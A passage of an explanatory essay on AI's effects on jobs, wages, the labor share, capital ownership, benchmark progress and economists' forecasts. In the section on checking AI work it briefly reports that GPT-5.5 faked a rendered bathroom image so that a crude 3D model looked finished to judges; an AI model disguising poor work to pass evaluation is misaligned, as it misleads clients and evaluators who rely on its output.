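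Spending by the rich could also keep everyone employed at low pay. Suppose AI replaces a million workers who earned $100,000 each, and the $100 billion goes to the AI's owners. They save $40 billion, spend $30 billion on things that machines make, and $30 billion on services that people provide. If wages can fall far enough, the spending on services employs all million workers again, at $30,000 each. George would be right about jobs, but the workers would have lost 70% of their pay. They would lose less if competition forced the owners to pass some of the $100 billion on to customers through lower prices.

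George also says that exposure to AI seems to be driving above-trend wage growth, especially in computer systems design. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Davis of the Dallas Fed offers a less optimistic interpretation, that AI helps experienced workers but replaces beginners. If so, average pay in an industry could rise partly because the industry employs fewer beginners.

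### The Apollo wage study

The most direct evidence that AI is holding down pay comes from a July 2026 study by Edlich and Slok of the investment firm Apollo Global Management. They estimate that AI reduced real wage growth in highly exposed occupations by 6.7%, with no detectable effect on employment. They infer that companies are taking the gains from AI by limiting pay growth instead of cutting staff.

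They count an occupation as highly exposed if people use Claude for at least half of its tasks, weighted by importance. Only 11 of their 321 occupations qualify, with 5.8 million workers, or 3.7% of the labor force. They measured how average real pay changed between 2015–2022 and 2023–2025, and compared the change in the exposed occupations with the change in the others. The 6.7% is therefore a difference in the level of pay, not in its annual growth. Someone who would otherwise earn $60,000 would earn about $3,900 less.

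The estimated loss is largest, at 10.7%, in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations. In the highest-paid quarter, it is too small to distinguish from zero.

These results depend heavily on the cutoff for high exposure. When Edlich and Slok lowered it from 50% of tasks to 40%, the loss shrank to 1.9%, and when they raised it to 60%, the loss was 1.7% and no longer statistically significant. They write that the main result "sits between these estimates", but it is more than three times as large as either. If AI were pushing wages down, the loss should be largest in the occupations that use it most, but it was smallest at the 60% cutoff.

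Raising the cutoff removes only statistical assistants, software testers, financial analysts and database architects, so most of the 6.7% seems to come from those four occupations, which employ about a tenth of the workers in the group. The study's appendix shows how pay changed in each occupation after ChatGPT's release.

| Highly exposed occupation | Share of US workers | Change in real pay, 2022–2024 |
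|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 1.73% | +2.6% |
| Sales representatives (non-technical) | 0.70% | −1.3% |
| Market research analysts | 0.33% | +2.1% |
| Financial and investment analysts | 0.25% | −0.2% |
| Computer programmers | 0.24% | −6.1% |
| Data entry keyers | 0.14% | +3.2% |
| Medical records specialists | 0.12% | +2.1% |
| Database architects | 0.08% | −2.7% |
| Software testers | 0.05% | −2.9% |
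| Medical transcriptionists | 0.03% | −1.5% |
| Statistical assistants | 0.02% | −5.4% |

The simple average of these changes in real pay is a 0.9% fall for the eleven occupations, compared with a 0.4% rise for all 321. That gap of 1.3 percentage points is much smaller than the estimated loss of 6.7%, so most of the loss must come from other years, possibly including years before ChatGPT. Weighted by the number of workers, real pay in the eleven occupations rose by about 0.8%, and almost two-thirds of the workers were in occupations where it rose.

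The study's most alarming number, a 24.3% loss for service workers, appears to rest on a single occupation, medical transcriptionist, which employs about 50,000 people. It is the only service job among the eleven highly exposed occupations. Edlich and Slok name waiters, police officers and childcare workers as examples of service workers, but none of those jobs is highly exposed. They advise caution about the 24.3% figure.

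The study also can't show that companies cut pay instead of jobs, because the margin of error for its employment finding runs from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about a tenth. Edlich and Slok acknowledge that the aftermath of the pandemic may have affected their results.

Apollo's interests don't obviously explain the finding, which complicates what Slok had been telling investors. As recently as 29 May, he had published a note called "Zero Evidence of AI-Related Job Losses" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*). He had also helped popularize the Jevons argument that George uses.

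Other researchers have found the opposite or no change. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found that earnings in highly exposed occupations rose after ChatGPT's release. They gave more weight to comparison occupations whose earlier trends resembled those of the exposed ones, which helps account for changes that began before ChatGPT. In the first version of their payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that companies had adjusted mainly by employing fewer young people, with little change in base pay.

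All three studies could miss the workers who lose most. If a graduate can't find a programming job and works in a restaurant instead, she earns less than she would have as a programmer, but programmers' pay stays the same. The graduate records described earlier capture this loss, and they show a 13% fall in initial earnings for the most exposed majors. The evidence of lower pay is therefore stronger for people shut out of exposed jobs than for people who have them.

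### Worse jobs instead of fewer

Some critics on the labor side think counting jobs misses most of the harm. The journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote a history of the Luddites, describes the AI jobs crisis as a series of decisions by managers to cut labor costs and tighten control. He has collected accounts from artists, writers and translators whose work has become scarcer or worse paid.

Hollywood screenwriters fought over AI's effect on their pay and work in their 2023 strike. Studios pay less for a rewrite than for an original script, so writers feared that studios would hire them to fix drafts written by AI. They would have kept their jobs but earned lower fees for less interesting work. The contract that ended the strike barred studios from treating AI's output as source material or requiring writers to use AI.

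Autor and Thompson give an economic reason this could happen more widely. They argue that AI will change the value of expertise as well as eliminate jobs. If it takes over the parts of a job that require training, more people can do the rest. Pay then falls even as the number of jobs grows, as it did for inventory clerks, and by George's measure such an occupation would be a success.

Workers may also have less power to resist low pay or poor working conditions. People usually get a raise or escape a bad manager by changing jobs, and Ahn and Carollo found that job switching has fallen more among workers exposed to AI. A customer service representative whose employer gives the easy calls to a chatbot may spend the whole day on angry or complicated ones and be unable to find a better job.

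The figures in Edlich and Slok's appendix are mixed on this. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of interpreters and translators grew by 2.3% while their real pay fell by 2%, which is the pattern the critics describe. Customer service jobs fell by 5.3% while pay rose. The number of writers and authors fell by 11.5% and their real pay fell by 12.7%, though Hollywood was also cutting production for other reasons. These figures leave out the self-employed, and many translators and writers are freelancers, whose rates a client can cut without laying anyone off.

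Workers' discontent is easier to document than worse working conditions. In a June 2026 survey of 1,005 workers by the company Software Finder, which Lichtenberg also reports, half said they were resisting new AI tools, and only 16% thought their employer was adopting AI for its genuine business value. These answers show distrust of employers but don't measure how much AI has changed the work. The critics have a plausible case in particular trades, but much less evidence that jobs have become worse across the economy.

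### Real wages and the labor share

Nationally, wages have fallen behind prices, whatever the cause. Average hourly earnings were $38.10 in November 2026, up 3.0% from a year earlier, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which reproduces the official data. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called this wage growth the lowest in more than five years. Rainey puts inflation over roughly the same period at 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought about 0.7% less than the year before. To keep up with prices, hourly pay would have had to be 26 cents higher, or about $9 more for an average week.

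Weekly pay held up a little better because people worked slightly longer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) shows that the average workweek grew from 34.2 to 34.4 hours in the year to October, and average weekly earnings rose by 3.7%, roughly in line with inflation.

AI probably explains little of the fall in real hourly pay. Even if Edlich and Slok's 6.7% figure is right, it applies to 3.7% of workers, so it would lower average pay by about 0.25% over three years. They consider their estimate a lower bound, but AI's effect would have to be several times larger to account for a 0.7% fall in a single year. In *Six Takeaways from the November Jobs Report*, the economist Baker (2026) sees only limited evidence that AI is affecting the labor market. He also sees signs that wage growth is picking up, especially for low-wage workers, the main losers in the Apollo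 study.

The labor share has fallen over a much longer period. Employee pay and benefits fell from about 58% of gross domestic income in 1970 to the low fifties by the early 2010s. Each percentage point is now worth about $330 billion a year, or roughly $2,000 for every employed American.

Pessimists would expect labor's share of income to fall if machines were taking over tasks, but this decline came long before ChatGPT. Shareholders receive only part of the country's remaining income, which also includes taxes on production, the earnings of the self-employed and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. This replacement cost grows when companies buy many computers that last only a few years.

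AI can also reduce the labor share without replacing any workers. If a chip company with few employees makes enormous profits, total income rises by more than total pay, and the share falls even though no worker earns less. By contrast, the $28 billion a year that Edlich and Slok think exposed workers are losing is less than 0.1% of national income. If the labor share falls further during the AI boom, the decline alone won't show how much is due to lower pay and how much to new profits.

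### Who would own the machines

These effects are small next to what could happen if machines could operate without any workers. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, examines who would receive the income in that case. It does not predict when such machines will arrive.

Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers. Just as a third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, each additional piece of capital earned less as the rich accumulated more, while workers became more productive and their wages rose. They compare this to oasis owners who dig so many new wells that water becomes cheap and their combined income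 falls.

Robots that could run factories and build more robots would remove this correction. Each additional robot would be useful no matter how many already existed, so capital's share of income would approach 100%, as in Restrepo's model. Trammell and Patel call this the Jevons case, because total spending on robots keeps rising as their number grows. George also uses the Jevons paradox, but to argue that workers will be in demand.

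The distribution of income would then depend on who owned capital. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything.

| What people own or earn | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| US income today, before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Highest recorded for income in any country (South Africa, 2014) | 0.63 |
| US wealth today | 0.75 |
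| US ownership of public stocks | Over 0.9 |

If all kinds of capital gained equally from automation, income would become about as unequal as wealth is now. Trammell and Patel expect it to become even more unequal, because about a quarter of Americans have no wealth and the poorer half hold about 50% of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. An ordinary house doesn't help produce chips or robots. The biggest gains would go to company shares, and 42% of Americans owned none in 2022. Many of the fastest-growing companies aren't on the stock market. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now.

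The gap could then keep growing. Suppose one family has $10 million, earns 10% a year and reinvests four-fifths of it, while another has $100,000, earns 5% and reinvests a fifth. The first fortune grows by 8% a year and the second by 1%. After 30 years they are worth about $101 million and $135,000, so the richer family has gone from 100 times as wealthy to almost 750 times. Today, the poorer family's children might catch up by earning high salaries or starting a company. They couldn't do either if machines did all the work, including the entrepreneur's, so the underclass would be permanent.

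The argument assumes that machines can completely replace human labor. Trammell and Patel write that if people remained a bottleneck for some important goods and services, demand for labor would "go off the charts" and the labor share could even rise. The argument also depends on tax policy. They think a steeply progressive tax on capital could limit inequality, and that heavy taxation would be easier to justify once nobody needed an incentive to work. But owners could move their robots to countries with lower taxes, so governments would have to cooperate.

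According to TBPN Digest's *AI inequality and the 22nd century* (2026), Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, asks why people should care who owns the robots if the robots produce everything they want. He thinks people fixate on what others have even when they have plenty themselves.

Thompson is right that inequality and poverty are different. If output grew twentyfold, transferring 5% of it would provide as much as the country produces today. But somebody would have to make that transfer, because people with no wages and no capital can't buy what robots make, however cheap it is. Ownership also brings political power, and people who depend on the owners' generosity have little leverage if that generosity stops, which is close to Amodei's worry about democracy. Thompson's point would be reassuring only if people had a secure claim to some of the abundance.

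In September 2026, Anish Acharya, another Andreessen Horowitz partner, responded to a common fear on social media that anyone who doesn't work at a top AI lab or use the latest tools will be left behind. *A16z Partner Dismisses Fears of AI Creating a Permanent Underclass* summarizes his view that the idea is an absurd, dark fantasy. He argues that AI tools and opportunities are spread far more widely than in earlier technology booms, and that AI companies are competing healthily instead of giving way to one monopoly.

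Acharya has a good point about access. Someone with a cheap subscription can now build software that once took a team, and competition between AI companies keeps the price low. But everyone else has the same tools, and George reports that the number of new apps is growing by 60% a year. If customers spent the same total amount on 60% more apps, the average app's revenue would fall by more than a third.

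Competition also doesn't answer Trammell and Patel, who argue that the owners of capital would receive nearly all income because workers would no longer be needed, even if thousands of firms competed and none had a monopoly. Wide ownership of the companies would help, but using a company's chatbot doesn't give anyone a share of it. Venture capital is one of the main ways to buy into AI companies while they are still private. According to the disclaimer under George's essay, Andreessen Horowitz offers its funds only to investors who meet certain qualifications under federal securities law.

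## How fast AI is advancing and what forecasters expect

The employment figures describe the effects of AI between 2023 and 2026, when AI changed a great deal. In October 2025, just before the firms George cites answered their surveys, the best AI agent could complete one in forty of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index test. A year later, the best agent could complete two in five.

### Freelance projects and office tasks

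*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) draws its test mostly from work that freelancers had already done for clients. The researchers, mainly at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, bought samples from experienced freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and added some from elsewhere. The 240 projects include floor plans, animated advertisements, product designs and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

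An AI agent receives the client's brief and files. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The agent's score is the share of projects that pass.

| Date | Best AI agent's score |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% |
| March 2026 | 4.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| July 2026 | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| November 2026 | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

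When it released Fable 5.2, Anthropic published the November score and scores of about 21% for its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the improvement comes from better test conditions. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents in the July round had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticize their drafts. But two other models in that round scored only 6.3% and 8.3% with similar help. This suggests that much of Fable 5's lead probably came from the model itself, though Fable 5 also had a larger budget.

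Long projects were no harder to automate than short ones. Models failed at some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours.

Scores are much higher on GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work. The 1,320 tasks take an expert seven hours on average and cover 44 occupations, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year in the United States. Other experts compare unlabeled work by AI and by a professional. On a subset of 220 tasks, the best model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored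 83%.

That same month, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4.2%. The difference from GDPval probably comes largely from the kind of work, because the index includes a lot of design, video and 3D modeling. Grading may also matter, because GDPval's scores depend more on personal preference. Its experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, compared with more than 94% for the index's judges.

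A high score also doesn't show that using AI is worth the money. Suppose a client tries AI first and hires a freelancer if it fails. If AI succeeds 15.8% of the time, it saves an average of $100 in fees on a $633 project, the mean price in the index. Trying it is worthwhile only if running the model and checking its work cost less than $100. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. At a success rate of 41.3%, the saving rises to $261. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) says that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2, though cheaper models may eventually do the same work.

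### Finishing a project and doing a job

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both test tasks that someone has already defined. GDPval's prompts contain all the necessary background, and its tasks require no conversations with colleagues and no knowledge that people pick up only on the job. The Remote Labor Index leaves out physical work and projects that involve dealing with people. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that Fable 5.2 is close to matching most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He adds that this excludes most jobs, because using a computer is only one of the many tasks they involve.

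Researchers at Epoch AI, an organization that studies AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks resembling their own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and judged the results by the standards they apply to staff (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of these newer models met the standard for an employee. Eleven tasks at one research organization are a small sample, but the results are a useful check on GDPval's higher scores.

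Arvind Narayanan uses software engineering to explain the difference. Engineers decide what to build, write and debug the code, and deliver it, which includes testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and answering for what goes wrong. Narayanan estimates that coding was about a third of the work before AI. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, an engineer could produce at most 50% more, far less than the tenfold gain people sometimes expect.

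Freelancers have less of this protection, because the client has already decided what to order. If an illustrator lives on commissions, an AI that can complete them comes close to replacing the job.

Someone also has to check each result, because a client can't tell from a 41.3% success rate whether a particular floor plan is right. AI is still poor at checking. An AI judge built by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and a judge had to open the 3D file to notice that the actual model was crude.

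Even so, checking AI's work can take much less time than doing the work. GDPval's experts needed a little over an hour for each comparison. If a professional spends one hour checking each seven-hour task and redoes the 17% that fail, the average task takes about 2.2 hours (1 + 0.17 × 7). A department that did only such tasks would need less than a third of its former working hours for the same output. Unless demand for the work grows much larger, AI can therefore reduce the number of jobs in an occupation long before it can fully do any one of them.

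### The case for slow change

Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, divides the debate into three camps.

| Camp | When AI will do many work tasks reliably | Creation of new jobs | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | Within 5 to 10 years | Weak | Dario Amodei, Anton Korinek |
| Patient | In more than 10 years | Moderate | Arvind Narayanan, Daron Acemoglu |
| Excited | Views vary | Strong | Marc Andreessen, David Autor |

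The excited camp disagrees about what it will take to create the jobs. Andreessen expects markets to do it by themselves, while Autor considers it possible if institutions encourage uses of AI that help workers. George's essay shares Andreessen's view.

The patient view draws heavily on "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to affect the economy as electricity did, over decades, while people turn inventions into useful products and organizations learn to work with them. They still compare AI's importance to that of the Industrial Revolution.

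Narayanan defended the argument on 9 July 2026 in a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul. He thinks people who have tried AI at work and given up may know something about its limits that the industry doesn't. Their most frequently mentioned concern is reliability. An agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks is useful if it always succeeds at the same ones, because a company can give it only those. It is much less useful if any task might fail. His team found that AI's accuracy had risen sharply over about two years, but its reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points.

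Other obstacles lie outside the models. Companies have to connect AI to their systems and give it professional knowledge that nobody has written down. In some fields the law prohibits useful applications, often for good reasons. Narayanan argues that a new model can't remove these obstacles on the day of its release, so no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

Narayanan applies this even to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. Many in the industry expect it to lead almost automatically to humanlike AI, a transformed economy and superintelligence. He treats these as separate achievements, none of which guarantees the others. An AI that improved itself might design better drugs, but testing one on patients can still take 10 to 15 years.

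He says the comparison with earlier technologies holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". He names recursive self-improvement as a possible cause, but doubts that the change would be immediate.

Narayanan also shares George's view of demand and uses the same phrase, "lump-of-labor fallacy." He says employment in software engineering has grown about 10,000-fold since programmers wrote in machine code, because people wanted far more software. He also cites translation, where AI was close to human quality almost a decade ago but the number of translators has stayed roughly stable. However, Edlich and Slok's figures show that translators' real pay has slipped.

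Events since the spring have weakened the patient camp's doubts about what AI can do. In April, Tawil could cite the 4.2% score on the Remote Labor Index as evidence that models failed at complicated work, but the best score is now ten times as high. Mollick found in November that Fable 5.2's weaknesses were no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. Narayanan said in July that AI seemed nowhere near the sudden insights behind great discoveries, but by October it had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. He could reply that a proof can be checked, unlike a decision about what a customer needs, and he always expected AI to do best where checking is possible.

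The argument about slow adoption has held up better, since most American workplaces still did not use AI in late 2026. But spending on AI has grown faster than most forecasters expected, and by July OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year. That is only about 3% of what workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn, though a dollar spent on AI may replace several dollars of labor.

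Competition could also speed up adoption. An established insurer might need ten years to reorganize its claims department around AI, while a new insurer could start with a small staff and win the older company's customers with lower prices. The older company's slow adoption would then protect its employees only until it lost those customers. Tawil lists such competitors among the alarmed camp's reasons for expecting faster layoffs.

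### What economists expect

Most economists expect AI to advance quickly but the economy to change slowly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the average economist put the chance of "moderate" or "rapid" AI progress by 2030 at 61%, and AI experts gave almost the same answer. The survey also covered the general public and superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records).

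In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in every group expected economic growth of 2.5% a year, while government agencies and private firms typically forecast around 2%. Respondents expected labor force participation, the share of adults who work or look for work, to decline slightly, by about as much as population changes would explain.

The survey also asked what would happen if progress were rapid. In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people can. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) gives the economists' forecasts for it:

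| | 2025 | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Unemployment rate | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Labor force participation | 62.6% | 59% | 55% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |

An unemployment rate of 6% is well below the 10 to 20% that Amodei warned of, and the United States has often had higher rates. But many people would also leave the labor force. Together, the two forecasts imply that the share of adults with jobs would fall from about 60% in 2025 to 52% in 2050. The experts attributed roughly half of the fall in participation, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. Those jobs could be lost permanently without the mass unemployment that George denies.

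The forecasts that assume rapid AI progress also vary widely. HCAMag, a human resources publication, reports a range for labor force participation in 2050 from 45.5% at the 10th percentile to 61% at the 90th. The low end would mean more than one in four of today's workers and job seekers leaving the labor force, while the high end would be close to today's rate. If AI progressed slowly, the economists expected participation of 59.2%.

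Experts disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it will arrive. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* points out that two economists can both give rapid AI progress a 20% chance and still expect very different growth and labor force participation. They may disagree about how fast firms would adopt AI or whether new jobs would replace old ones.

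The median forecast of 3.5% growth is surprisingly low for a scenario in which machines outperform people at most work, including physical work. In Korinek, Jones and colleagues' extreme scenario, the economy grows by 15% a year even though AI does far less of the work than in the survey's scenario. The economists surveyed may have good reasons to expect slow adoption or shortages of energy and materials. They may also have found it hard to imagine an economy so different from any they have studied.

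### Why good AI forecasters can be wrong about jobs

Forecasters have tended to underestimate progress in AI itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what the company heads promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

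Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate of when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, yet AI was already solving important open problems in 2026. Todd expected more progress than most, but still predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. AI use also grew faster than expected. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

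Other forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at a survey whose median forecast for the top FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. But the same respondents underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. Their record suggests that AI progress is somewhat predictable a year ahead, but it doesn't help much in judging forecasts for 2030 or 2050.

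The cautious forecasters have been right about employment so far. Todd notes that he and most others expected no large effects on jobs or economic growth by now, and there have been none. Company leaders like Amodei were among the most accurate about the technology, but unemployment has so far moved away from his forecast.

A forecast about jobs depends not only on what AI can do, but also on how much firms use it and how many of the lost jobs extra demand restores. Forecasters with identical records on AI capabilities can therefore make very different predictions about jobs. Suppose two forecasters correctly predict that AI will be able to do 60% of an occupation's work. One expects firms to use it for 20% of the work and extra demand to restore three-quarters of the lost jobs, so she predicts a 5% fall in employment. The other expects firms to use it for 40% of the work and extra demand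 to restore a quarter of the lost jobs, so he predicts a 30% fall.

Forecasters also get less practice at predicting AI's effects on jobs than at predicting its test scores. A new model's scores arrive within weeks and show clearly whose forecast was right. Employment responds over years and also depends on interest rates, immigration and recessions, so people can argue about how much of the change AI caused long after the forecast's deadline.

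The cautious forecasters may also have been right about jobs for a reason that no longer applies. If they expected few losses because they thought AI would still be weak in 2026, they need to reconsider. They have less reason to if they expected firms to take decades to adopt even very capable AI, although the growth in spending is a sign that adoption may be faster than that.
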